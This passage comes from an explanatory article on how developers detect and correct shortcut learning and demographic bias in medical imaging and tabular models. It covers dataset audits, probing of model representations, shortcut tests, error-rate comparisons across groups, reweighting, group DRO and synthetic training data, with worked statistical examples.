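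The figure is a rough upper limit on the loss from a single attribute. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because a complete reversal is unlikely and most real attributes are harder to detect than a watermark. But a model may use several shortcuts at once, which this calculation does not include.

The evidence that the scores predict harm comes mainly from tests with artificial marks. Pavlak and colleagues tested 36 combinations of mark and strength of association. The method classed 32 as visible, and the other four all used light image compression, which had almost no effect on the models. Among marks with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80). Only tests on a model trained on the real data can show whether it uses the year or the camera.

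### Testing with part of the input

The input can also contain shortcuts that don't correspond to any recorded attribute. Researchers who work with language data look for them by training a model on only part of the input. If the model still gives the right answers, that part reveals the label.

A common language task gives a model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone shouldn't be enough to answer. But annotators who have to write a contradiction often use words such as "nobody" or "never", and a model can learn to associate these words with contradiction. Testing a model that sees only the second sentence can reveal this problem. Suppose the three answers are equally common, so guessing is right 33% of the time, and this model is right 60% of the time. Much of the success of a model that scores 85% on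 the full task may then come from the wording.

*Label leakage unmasked* describes an extreme case in autism screening data. The toddlers' labels were screening results rather than diagnoses. A fixed rule calculated them from questionnaire answers that were also among the model's inputs, so a model only had to relearn the rule. The audit removed the answers and trained three families of models on demographic attributes alone. Their AUCs were within 0.04 of one another, so the choice of model made little difference once the leak was gone.

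The test works for images too. Pavlak and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers removed the medically relevant features from pictures of skin lesions and measured how well a model could still classify them.

A low score does not prove that the data are free of bias, because a shortcut may depend on how the parts relate to each other. For example, if the second sentence repeats most of the first whenever the first implies it, this pattern cannot be detected from either sentence alone.

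### Filling in missing demographics

Most of these checks require demographic information about the people in the data, but hospital databases can lack records of race for a large share of patients, as in Acitores Cortina and colleagues' study. Developers sometimes infer such attributes from names, addresses, photographs or voices.

Suppose 10% of people belong to group B and the rest to group A. A tool that infers people's groups correctly identifies 80% of B but assigns 5% of A to B. It puts 12.5% of people in B, and only 64% of those belong there. If a disease affects 30% of B and 10% of A, the inferred groups will show rates of about 23% and 10.5%, so the measured gap will be about 12 points instead of 20. Developers who know the tool's error rates can correct its estimate of B's share, since (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) is 10%. They can estimate those rates by asking a random sample of the people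 which group they belong to.

The correction is harder when the errors are related to the label. ICT&Health mentions a model that predicted people's gender from photographs of their eyes and turned out to rely mainly on mascara. If women who are ill wear less make-up, such a tool will class many of them as men, and the illness will look rarer among women than it is.

Testing whether an attribute can be detected in the data is also meaningless if the attribute was inferred from that same data. If a network inferred each patient's sex from the scans, another network will be able to predict that inferred sex from the same scans, whether or not it is correct.

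Developers can also treat people with missing attributes as separate groups. The intensive-care audit kept "declined to answer" and "unable to obtain" as categories of ethnicity, which at least lets developers compare these patients with the others.

### What an inspection can miss

G-AUDIT can only score attributes that somebody recorded. Pavlak and colleagues could assess rulers in HAM10000 because other researchers had already noted which pictures contained one. One possible remedy is to search for unlisted visible features with a model. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes one such proposal, in which a model trained on medical images and text checks a dataset concept by concept.

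The categories may also be too broad. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients overall, and the category "Asian" combines two equally large groups with rates of 10% and 30%. The category's rate is also 20%, so membership in it seems unrelated to the label. In the intensive-care data, Drenkow and colleagues merged categories with fewer than 100 patients, such as Guatemalan and Honduran, to have enough examples for the calculation. This was statistically reasonable, but it hides any difference between the merged groups.

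Scoring attributes one at a time can also miss a shortcut. A clinic might photograph ill women and healthy men with one camera, and healthy women and ill men with another. If the four groups are equally large, neither sex nor camera predicts illness on its own, so each has a utility of zero, but the two together predict it perfectly.

The opposite error is to treat medical knowledge as bias. Patients on ventilators are more likely to die because they are more seriously ill, and a model would be worse without this information. But ventilator use also depends on a hospital's equipment and habits, so it can be partly signal and partly shortcut. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the lesion's location on the body out of their ranking for HAM10000 because these are relevant to the diagnosis. They could not have made that decision from the scores alone, and Drenkow and colleagues likewise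 leave it to experts in the field.

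## How can one tell whether a detected pattern affects the results?

A pattern in the data does not necessarily affect the model trained on it. Suppose a ruler appears beside 30% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the harmless ones in a collection of skin photographs. Someone worried about the rulers could be making any of four claims, each needing its own test.

| Claim about the pattern | In the ruler example | Test |
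|---|---|---|
| It is present in the data | Rulers go with malignant lesions | Count rulers by label |
| It is readable from the model | The model's internal representation differs between pictures with and without a ruler | Train a small classifier on the representation |
| The model uses it | A ruler changes the model's answer | Edit the picture, break the link in the test data, or retrain without the link |
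| It is harmful in use | The model misses more cancers at clinics that don't use rulers | Compare error rates where doctors will use the model |

Methods that inspect only the dataset, such as G-AUDIT, cannot show that a finished model uses a pattern. Showing harm also takes separate evidence, because a model may use the rulers without making more mistakes in the clinics that adopt it. If a model makes more mistakes about one group, the cause can also be something other than a shortcut.

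### Comparing error rates between groups

Disaggregated evaluation is the most direct test for harm, but it needs many cases from each group. Suppose a model detects 45 of the 50 cases in one group, or 90%. The 95% Wilson interval, a range that stays fairly reliable in small samples, runs from about 79% to 96%. If the model detects 95% of cases among everyone else, this group could be 16 points behind or slightly ahead. If the model detected 450 of 500 cases in the group, the interval would narrow to about 87–92%.

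Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that only people who have the disease count towards a detection rate. If a tenth of each group is ill, developers need 500 people from a group to get 50 cases. To have an 80% chance (a power of 80%) of finding a difference between detection rates of 90% and 80%, they need about 200 cases, or 2,000 people, in each group.

Many datasets fall far short of this. In an example about acute kidney injury from *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, a standard calculation gives a minimum of 511 patients for developing a model. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, most of them presumably without the injury.

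A test that finds no gap in a small group is weak evidence that no gap exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation with a planted gap of 15 percentage points. The test detected it in about 9% of runs with 5 examples from the group and about 95% with 120. Some groups are too small for any result to count as significant, a limit that *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates for different group sizes. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group by chance about 6% of the time, so no outcome in that group could pass the usual 5% threshold.

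The choice of formula for the confidence interval also matters. If a model detects 50 of 50 cases, the common Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. In simulations of a related measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that Wald intervals were seriously inaccurate in very small groups and closer to correct in groups of about 200 or more people.

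Developers can avoid treating a lack of evidence of a gap as proof of equality by deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how one company checks software that handles insurers' advance approval of treatment. The company tolerates differences of up to 5 percentage points and treats a comparison with less than 80% power as inconclusive. This standard is demanding. Even if a model detects exactly 90% of cases in both groups, each group needs at least about 280 cases for the 95% interval for the difference to fit within 5 percentage points either way.

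### Why the best possible model can have unequal error rates

A well-measured gap in accuracy between groups may still come from differences between their patients rather than from a fault in the model. Suppose that, in every group, 5% of people with a clear X-ray and 60% of people with a shadow have a disease. The most accurate rule calls people with a clear X-ray healthy and people with a shadow diseased, so it is right for 95% of the first and 60% of the second.

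| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a shadow | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 81% |
| Ill people detected | 57% | 89% |

No rule based on these X-rays could be more accurate for either group, yet accuracy differs by more than 10 points between the groups. The group with lower accuracy has the higher detection rate, so which group seems badly served depends on the measure. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ in their characteristics or in how common the outcome is, even the best predictor generally performs unequally across them, however large and representative the dataset.

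They suggest adding a controlled comparison. In this example, developers would weight the whole population so that 40% of people have a shadow, as in group B, and recalculate accuracy. Accuracy is then 81%, the same as in B, so the mix of X-rays explains the gap. If a difference remained, the developers would have to look for another cause.

What to hold constant depends on how the data arose. In this example the shadow determines the risk, so developers should hold the shadow constant. If groups differ only in how common a disease is, and the disease looks the same in everyone, they should hold the disease constant instead. When Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census survey data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in model performance for predicting income than for predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

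A bad model can also pass the controlled comparison. For example, a model that learned too little about shadows because the training data included few people from B would pass, just as the best possible rule would. And if both the outcome and the group affect who enters the dataset, neither the plain nor the controlled comparison is reliable unless we know how people were selected.

Every test that counts errors also depends on accurate test labels, as the earlier example of missed diagnoses showed. Tests that only check whether an answer changes when the input changes can be run without labels, because they don't compare the answer with a correct one.

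### Reading an attribute from the model

Much of the research on whether a model uses a pattern that can be read from its representations concerns race in chest X-rays. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze its parameters and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict patients' self-reported race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, although the original network had not been trained to predict race.

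Networks trained directly to recognise race did better still. In the published version of the study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), they reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from other hospitals. A model given age, sex, diagnoses and body build instead of the image reached only about 0.65. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole.

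Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, named the frozen-network procedure SPLIT, short for supervised prediction layer information test. They argue that it cannot show whether a model uses the information the new layer detects. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, *u* and *v*. The disease layer adds them, while a new layer can distinguish men from women by subtracting *v* from *u*. If the sum is the same for both sexes, sex can be predicted perfectly from the representation but has no effect on the diagnosis.

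To test this, they applied SPLIT to four networks, including two that could not have learned a racial shortcut to disease.

| Network that supplied the representation | AUC for recognising Black patients |
|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random parameters | 0.67 |

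A network that had never processed an X-ray during training therefore gave the same result as the disease model. A high SPLIT score mostly reflects how much information about race the images contain. A low score is more informative, since a model can hardly use an attribute that can't be read from its representation. It also helps to compare a score with a floor and a ceiling. When Glocker and colleagues trained one network on disease, sex and race together, its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the SPLIT score for the disease model. The disease model had evidently kept much less information about race than it could have.

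Making an attribute harder to read doesn't reliably make a model fairer either. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained disease models on X-rays that either had everything but the lungs blacked out or were cropped to a box around the lungs. The table gives results on X-rays from another hospital.

| Images | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
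|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blacking out the surroundings made race hardest to detect but did not narrow the gap. Cropping narrowed the gap a little, but on X-rays from the original hospital it made race no harder to detect and widened the gap slightly.

### Separating demographics from diagnoses

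A network can also seem to detect an attribute when it is recognising the diagnosis instead, as with the made-up attribute in the skin images. For example, fibroadenoma, a harmless breast lump, is most common in young women, so a network that recognises it can predict that a patient is young.

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using 1.3 million microscope slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*. In their breast samples, people aged 20 to 34 made up 30% of the fibroadenoma cases and 10% of cases overall. The researchers ran slides from 25 organs through a pathology foundation model with fixed parameters, then trained models on its output to predict sex, age group and self-reported race.

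They grouped the written diagnoses for each organ by similarity and compared four ways of training:

- **As observed:** cases appear in their natural proportions.
- **Balanced:** each demographic category appears equally often.
- **Grouped at random:** every training step uses one case from each category, drawn from the whole pool.
- **Grouped by diagnosis:** every step again uses one case from each category, but all of them have similar diagnoses.

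| Training | AUC for sex | AUC for age group | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Balanced | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Grouped at random | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
| Grouped by diagnosis | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.594 |

These are averages over the organs. The grouped rows for age use fewer age categories in one or two organs, so they are not strictly comparable with the rows above them.

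Compared with grouping at random, matching the diagnoses lowers the AUC by 0.017 for age, 0.013 for race and only 0.005 for sex. The AUC for sex falls by 0.126 between the second and last rows, but random grouping alone lowers it by 0.121, probably because grouped training also changes how many cases the model trains on and how it updates its parameters. Comparing only those two rows would therefore exaggerate how much the diagnoses contribute to the model's ability to predict sex.

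A second check had similar results. Chen and colleagues reused the models trained on observed or balanced data and tested them only among cases with similar diagnoses. For the models trained on observed data, AUC fell by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. Some signals stayed strong even after training with matched diagnoses, with AUCs of 0.865 for sex in stomach tissue, 0.816 for age in breast tissue and 0.728 for race in skin.

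The broad mix of diagnoses therefore explains little of what the networks detect, but the rest is not necessarily biological. Cases with similar written diagnoses can still differ in severity, earlier treatment or the part of the body sampled. For skin, Chen and colleagues suggest both pigment and differences in who has a biopsy as explanations. All the slides also came from one health system, and an attribute that networks can predict at one institution may not be predictable at another. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at several institutions, while predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well between institutions and seemed to depend on other differences between the patients.

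The study does not test whether any cancer model uses demographic information. It identifies organs where one could.

### Changing the input or the test set

If developers can edit the suspect feature alone, they can test whether a model uses it. For example, they might paste a ruler into 200 photographs of harmless lesions. If the model classified 10% of the originals as malignant and 25% of the edited copies, something about the edit changed its answers. To check whether the ruler or the pasting caused the change, they could paste a plain strip of the same size into the originals and compare the results.

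Records are easier to edit than pictures, but a test that edits them can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built artificial patient records in which they knew the source of each disparity. Their test shifts the values in columns that stand in for group membership towards the average of a reference group and measures how the predictions change. It identified the cause in all 144 cases where they gave it the right columns. When they gave it the wrong ones, it detected none of the 48 cases in which the model was using a stand-in. Developers can guard against this by planting a known shortcut and checking that the test detects it.

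Nobody can edit race or age out of an X-ray in this way, because the information is spread across the whole image. Testers can instead change the mix of test cases so that the pattern disappears or reverses. In the earlier example, 80% of hospital A's scans and 20% of hospital B's show disease. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients whose outcome is the more common one at their hospital, and for 65% of the others.

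| Test set | Patients with their hospital's more common outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 80% | 89% |
| Link broken | 50% | 80% |
| Link reversed | 20% | 71% |

A standard test set, drawn at random from the same data, would give 89% and hide the problem. Developers can find it without new scans if the test set has enough patients in each combination of hospital and outcome. The drop is strong evidence of a shortcut but not proof, because the unusual patients may be harder to diagnose. For example, the few ill people at hospital B may have milder disease.

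### Retraining with the pattern strengthened or removed

Retraining avoids that difficulty by testing different models on the same patients. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a version for attributes such as age, which can be a legitimate clue to disease as well as a shortcut. They count an attribute's influence as a shortcut if it makes error rates less equal without making the model considerably better.

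Their main example is effusion, fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the network two outputs, one for effusion and one for the patient's age.
2. Vary the weight on the age output during training. A positive weight makes the shared part of the network keep more information about age, and a negative weight makes it discard some.
3. Train many models, here 25 weights with five random starts each, or 125 in all.
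4. For each model, measure how accurately a new layer can read age from the representation, and how much the rates of detection and false alarms vary with age.
5. Check whether models with more information about age also have more unequal error rates.

The researchers ran this on the original data and on two altered versions. They strengthened the link between age and effusion in one version by dropping some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. They removed the link in the other by dropping patients until the ages of those with and without effusion matched.

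| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age information and unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Link removed | Close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

The test therefore gave the expected result both when the researchers planted a shortcut and when they removed one. Removing the link did not lower the average AUC, which was 0.883, compared with 0.882 for the original data.

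The experiment also gives the clearest evidence that how well an attribute can be predicted from a model is a poor guide to harm. Brown and colleagues compared models from the two altered datasets that encoded age about equally well, with an average prediction error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. On their measure, performance differed by about 47% per decade of age when the link was strengthened, but by 1.6% when it was removed.

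A separate test on enlarged hearts showed a shortcut based on race, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the retrained models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

For acne, however, error rates did not vary significantly with the amount of age information in the model's representation, even though the representation revealed age and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions. Brown and colleagues therefore considered other reasons why the model missed acne more often in older people, such as acne looking different in older skin or labels of uneven quality.

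The test found no clear evidence of a shortcut for acne, but it does not rule one out. The correlation was 0.18 (*p* = 0.07), not far below the 0.22 (*p* = 0.02) that counted as a shortcut for effusion. Brown and colleagues also say that the test detects shortcuts but does not measure how much damage they do.

Retraining is expensive, and it requires access to the training data. The composition experiments described earlier are a simpler form of it.

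### Holding out a source and tracing errors

Developers who don't know which attribute to suspect can leave out a whole hospital, camera or year during training and test on it afterwards. With five hospitals, they would train five models, each leaving out a different hospital. A random split cannot replace this, because it puts scans from every hospital in both the training and test sets. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, models meant to detect pneumonia and Covid-19 had instead learned to recognise where the images came from.

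A drop in performance at the excluded hospital shows that something fails to carry over, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the patients, the scanners and the way doctors assign labels may all differ. A good result doesn't rule out a shortcut that the hospitals share. If all five use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that relies on signs of a portable scanner will do well at all of them but may fail at a sixth hospital.

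Tracing errors back to the training data can suggest what to test next. For a misclassified picture, developers look for the training examples whose removal would change the model's answer most. Retraining without each example in turn would be far too slow, so they estimate the effect or look up the training pictures with the most similar representations. If harmless lesions that a model called malignant repeatedly trace back to pictures of malignant lesions with rulers, the model may be treating the ruler as a sign of malignancy.

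A pattern noticed in a handful of pictures is only a suspicion, since people readily find a common theme in a small set. To check it, developers can remove the suspect examples, retrain the model, and compare it with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

### False alarms

Running many tests can produce patterns by chance. If none of 20 groups really differs from the rest and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Roy and colleagues' audit tests 15 attributes for each of 16 diseases, which makes 240 comparisons. If there are no real gaps, about 12 of these would be expected to look significant by chance.

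The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it to about 0.0002. That makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. Detecting a difference between 90% and 80% would take about 530 cases per group instead of 200. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues use, is less strict. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/240, the next with twice that, and so on. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as significant. This is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported gaps, on average.

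Neither correction helps if the test itself is faulty. *SHORTKIT-ML* reports that three of its detectors found a shortcut in random noise every time. The software looks for agreement between detectors, and requiring at least seven of 12 to agree eliminated false alarms on the artificial data. On real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged sex as a shortcut, depending on the network. Without the three faulty detectors, three to five of the remaining ten did.

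An easy safeguard is to shuffle the suspect attribute at random among the examples and rerun the whole test, which should then find no effect. Chen and colleagues did something similar by shuffling their diagnosis groups. AUC then changed by less than 0.001 on average, so dividing up the cases did not cause the small drops they had measured.

### A case from suspicion to verdict

In 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* raised the concern that models were wrongly labelling under-served patients as healthy. Glocker and colleagues investigated this concern in two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, using models that could label an X-ray as "no finding" or as showing an effusion.

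In CheXpert, 78% of scans came from White patients and 7% from Black patients. The Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the White patients, and effusion appeared in 33% of their scans, compared with 41% of White patients' scans. Race could be inferred from the models, but no more accurately than from a network trained on everyday photographs.

The researchers next compared error rates, setting each model's threshold so that 20% of patients with some finding would be wrongly labelled "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was about 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, which supported the suspicion. They then resampled the test sets so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. The error rates for "no finding" moved close to 20% in every group, and in CheXpert the gap seemed to disappear.

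The gap for "no finding" probably came from differences in age and disease between the groups, rather than from the model using race itself as a clue. Patients are still harmed, however, because at that threshold a Black patient with a disease was more likely to get a clean result. The developers would be wise to check whether the model misses disease in younger people generally.

The models still detected effusion less often in Black patients after resampling, however. In CheXpert the AUC was also lower for these patients, so moving the threshold would not be enough to close the gap. Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the models were using race. Training a network to predict both race and disease did not improve its detection of disease, and the main direction separating ill from healthy patients in the representation barely separated racial groups. But the scores for effusion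 were slightly shifted for Black patients, and these checks could have missed a weak link between race and the models' predictions.

The models did worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, at least when measured against the datasets' labels, and nobody has shown why. A racial shortcut may be the cause, since Brown and colleagues found one for enlarged hearts in CheXpert. Too few examples or less accurate labels could also produce the gap. It would help to repeat the shortcut test for effusion and race, and to have radiologists who don't know the patients' race relabel a random sample of scans from each group.

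## Can reweighting or synthetic data replace missing examples?

When developers can't collect more data, for example because a hospital has sent every scan it has or a survey has closed, they can give more weight to the few examples they have from a scarce group, or add synthetic ones. Either step can improve a model, but weighting adds no information about the group, and a synthetic example contains only what its generator learned from real data or made up.

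### What a weight does

Reweighting multiplies the influence of each example by:

weight = the group's share of the population ÷ its share of the sample

Suppose group B is 10% of the population but supplies only 100 of 10,000 examples, or 1%. Each of those examples gets a weight of 10, and each of the 9,900 from group A gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. B then makes up 10% of the weighted sample, as in the population. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification when they apply it to answers they have already collected. The same correction recovered the true disease rate of 12% from the covering sample of 500 people per group.

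Uneven weights make an average less precise. If values vary equally in both groups, the loss of precision follows from:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 18,180, so the effective sample size is about 5,500. With only 10 examples from B, each would have a weight of 100 and the effective sample size would fall to about 925. Reweighting could not make up for having no examples from B, because it only changes how much existing examples count.

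The figure of 5,500 applies to an average over the whole population, but everything the developers know about B still comes from 100 people. The standard error of B's disease rate, for example, is the same with or without weights. Weighting also makes one wrong label in B count as much as 11 in A.

Weighting corrects the proportions of groups in a sample but not how people were selected within each group. This may be why it did not remove the bias in the Household Pulse survey.

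### When weights change a model

Weights matter most when a model has to compromise between groups. In the drug example, where A needs 10 mg on average and B needs 14 mg, a model that must give everyone the same dose will set it at 10.04 mg if B supplies 1% of the examples. If B is weighted up to 10%, the model will set the dose at 10.4 mg, the best single dose for this population. If the model can tell the groups apart, giving each of B's examples 10 times the weight doesn't change B's dose.

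Reweighting makes errors on some examples count more than errors on others, so it may have little effect on a large neural network, which can often fit every training example. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) cites a known result for logistic regression, a simpler model. If a straight line can separate two classes perfectly, a model that trains for long enough ends up with the same line whatever weights the examples have. Developers who use weights therefore also need regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by ending training early.

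Collecting the right mix of examples works better than reweighting. Rolf and colleagues prove that if a model's losses vary equally in every group, weighting all examples equally gives the most precise estimate of its overall loss, which requires sampling the groups in the wanted proportions from the start. In their experiments, reweighting helped most when one group had almost no examples, but it helped less than a well-chosen mix would have. It made little difference in the data on online courses and incomes, and it increased the error in the data on book reviews.

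### Resampling and training for the worst group

Resampling has a similar purpose to weighting, but it changes how often the model trains on each example. Developers can repeat examples from small groups or discard some from large ones.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the goal instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO looks for the model *f* that minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

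minimise over *f*: max over groups *g* of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum covers the n_g examples in group *g*, where xᵢ is an example's input and yᵢ its label. In practice, the software repeatedly raises the weight of groups with a high loss during training. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.10 on A and 0.40 on B, and another has 0.15 and 0.25. If B is 10% of the data and A is the rest, the first model is better under ordinary training, which minimises the average loss (0.13 against 0.16). The second is better under group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group (0.25 against 0.40).

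The goal has a drawback when a group is hard for reasons that training can't change. If no model can get B's loss below 0.40, a model with a loss of 0.39 on A is as good by this standard as one with 0.10.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four standard tasks involving photographs and text. In each task, the label was linked to an attribute (for example, a bird's type to its background), and each combination of the two counted as a group.

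| Method | Accuracy for the worst group, average of four tasks | Points lost with weak regularisation | Points lost when choosing the model by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| Resampling to equal groups | 78.4% | 12.0 | 17.2 |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | 78.8% | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 10.3 | 14.9 |

Group DRO's lead came from one task, judging how two sentences relate. On the other three, all the corrections averaged 81–82%. Discarding examples did surprisingly well. The smallest group of bird pictures had 56 images, so the method kept only 224 of 4,795, yet accuracy for the worst group rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. The network had already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which is probably why so few images were enough.

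Developers train many versions of a model and keep one. The last column shows that if they choose by overall accuracy, they lose more than the correction gained. To choose by the worst group's accuracy, they need validation examples from that group.

### The wrong groups can make things worse

Reweighting by sex can fail to fix a model that does worse for one sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using an imitation of a real case in which resampling chest X-rays by sex had not closed a gap between men and women. Later work on the real case traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which were more common in one sex and which the model used as shortcuts.

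In their version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs and could use pacemakers as a shortcut. Relying on this shortcut gave the right answer in 95% of training images of one sex and 80% of the other, but in only 50% of test images. Weighting the training images by sex can't lower the share to 50%, because any mixture of the two sexes keeps it between 80% and 95%. Weighting the four combinations of pacemaker and fluid, each present or absent, can lower it to 50%.

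The researchers built three other datasets with the same structure, from digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. The table averages the results of resampling and group DRO over all four datasets. The "second attribute" is sex in the X-ray dataset and the corresponding attribute in the other three.

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy for the worse-off group on the second attribute | Gap between its two groups |
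|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Label and shortcut | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label, shortcut and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The same methods raised AUC by more than 0.07 or lowered it by up to 0.08, depending on how the data was grouped. Across four correction methods, grouping by the second attribute did harm in 10 of 16 experiments. When the right groups were chosen, errors in recording them mattered less. Resampling and group DRO still beat ordinary training when up to half of the group labels were noisy.

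Alloula and colleagues planted the shortcut, so they knew which groups to weight. Most developers first have to find the cause, using tests like the shortcut tests described earlier. The experiments also did not test under-representation, where the scarce group may be the right one to weight.

### Balancing can leave a link in place

Even with the right shortcut in view, balancing may not remove a model's reliance on it. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study joint balancing, which makes a label and an attribute statistically independent. Each example gets the weight:

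weight = P(label) × P(attribute) ÷ P(label and attribute together)

In the example where 80% of hospital A's scans and 20% of hospital B's show disease, a diseased scan from A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 0.625, and a diseased scan from B gets 2.5. Each hospital then has a weighted total of 500 diseased and 500 healthy scans. The effective sample size is 1,280, whereas discarding scans to get the same balance would leave 800.

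Schrouff and colleagues tested this by having a model sort handwritten digits into small and large. Coloured noise at the top of each picture was linked to the correct answer, so the model could use it as a shortcut. They then measured accuracy on pictures without that link.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
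| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, with a second shortcut left unbalanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, with colour depending on both label and attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The third row is the more familiar problem, since developers can only balance attributes they know about. The fourth is the same problem as the scanner that brightens images in the same way a disease does. Suppose the noise is red if the digit is large or the attribute is present, or both, and blue otherwise. Even after balancing, every blue picture shows a small digit, and two thirds of the red ones show a large digit.

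According to Schrouff and colleagues, balancing works under two conditions. First, among examples with the same label, the genuine signs of that label must be unrelated to the attribute. Second, once the data are balanced, the rest of the input must add no information about the label. Nobody can confirm these conditions from a table of counts, because they depend on how the data were generated.

In a test on real photographs of celebrities, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Balancing raised the worst group's accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. The researchers suspect that another, unrecorded attribute contributes to the remaining gap. A correction that works on one dataset may also fail on others. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps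 on data from the original source, but that this fairness did not transfer to other datasets.

### How developers make synthetic examples

Synthetic images usually come from a diffusion model. In training, a network learns to remove random noise that has been added to real pictures, using a description of each picture, such as the diagnosis and the patient's sex. To make a new picture, developers give the network pure noise and a description, and it removes the noise step by step.

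Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used such a model in three steps:

1. Train the generator on labelled images, plus any unlabelled ones available.
2. Generate equal numbers of images for each value of an attribute, such as sex or hospital, while keeping each diagnosis as common as in the real data.
3. Train the diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

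On chest X-rays from an outside dataset, adding synthetic images to the training data raised average AUC by 5.2% and cut the gap between the sexes by 44.6%, both in relative terms. For skin conditions, the researchers limited the training data to at most 100 images of the scarcer sex. Adding synthetic images raised the detection rate for three high-risk conditions by 27% on patients similar to those in the training data and by 64% on an Australian dataset.

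Some of these gains probably came from extra real images. The skin generator also trained on unlabelled pictures from the outside populations, including the Australian one, and a generator for tissue samples trained on 1.8 million unlabelled patches. Synthetic data can be a good way to use such images, but a developer without them will probably gain less. The X-ray result is harder to explain this way, because that generator had no images from the outside dataset. Synthetic data should also be compared with simpler methods. On tissue from a new hospital, synthetic images combined with random colour changes beat ordinary training by 48.5%, but beat the colour changes alone by only 3.2%.

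### What a generator does with a rare group

A generator has the same shortage of examples as the model it is meant to help. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained one called RoentGen-v2 on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, including 2,452 from Asian patients. They requested equal numbers of images from it for four racial and ethnic categories, about 156,000 each. Software checked whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age, and discarded a request after repeated failures.

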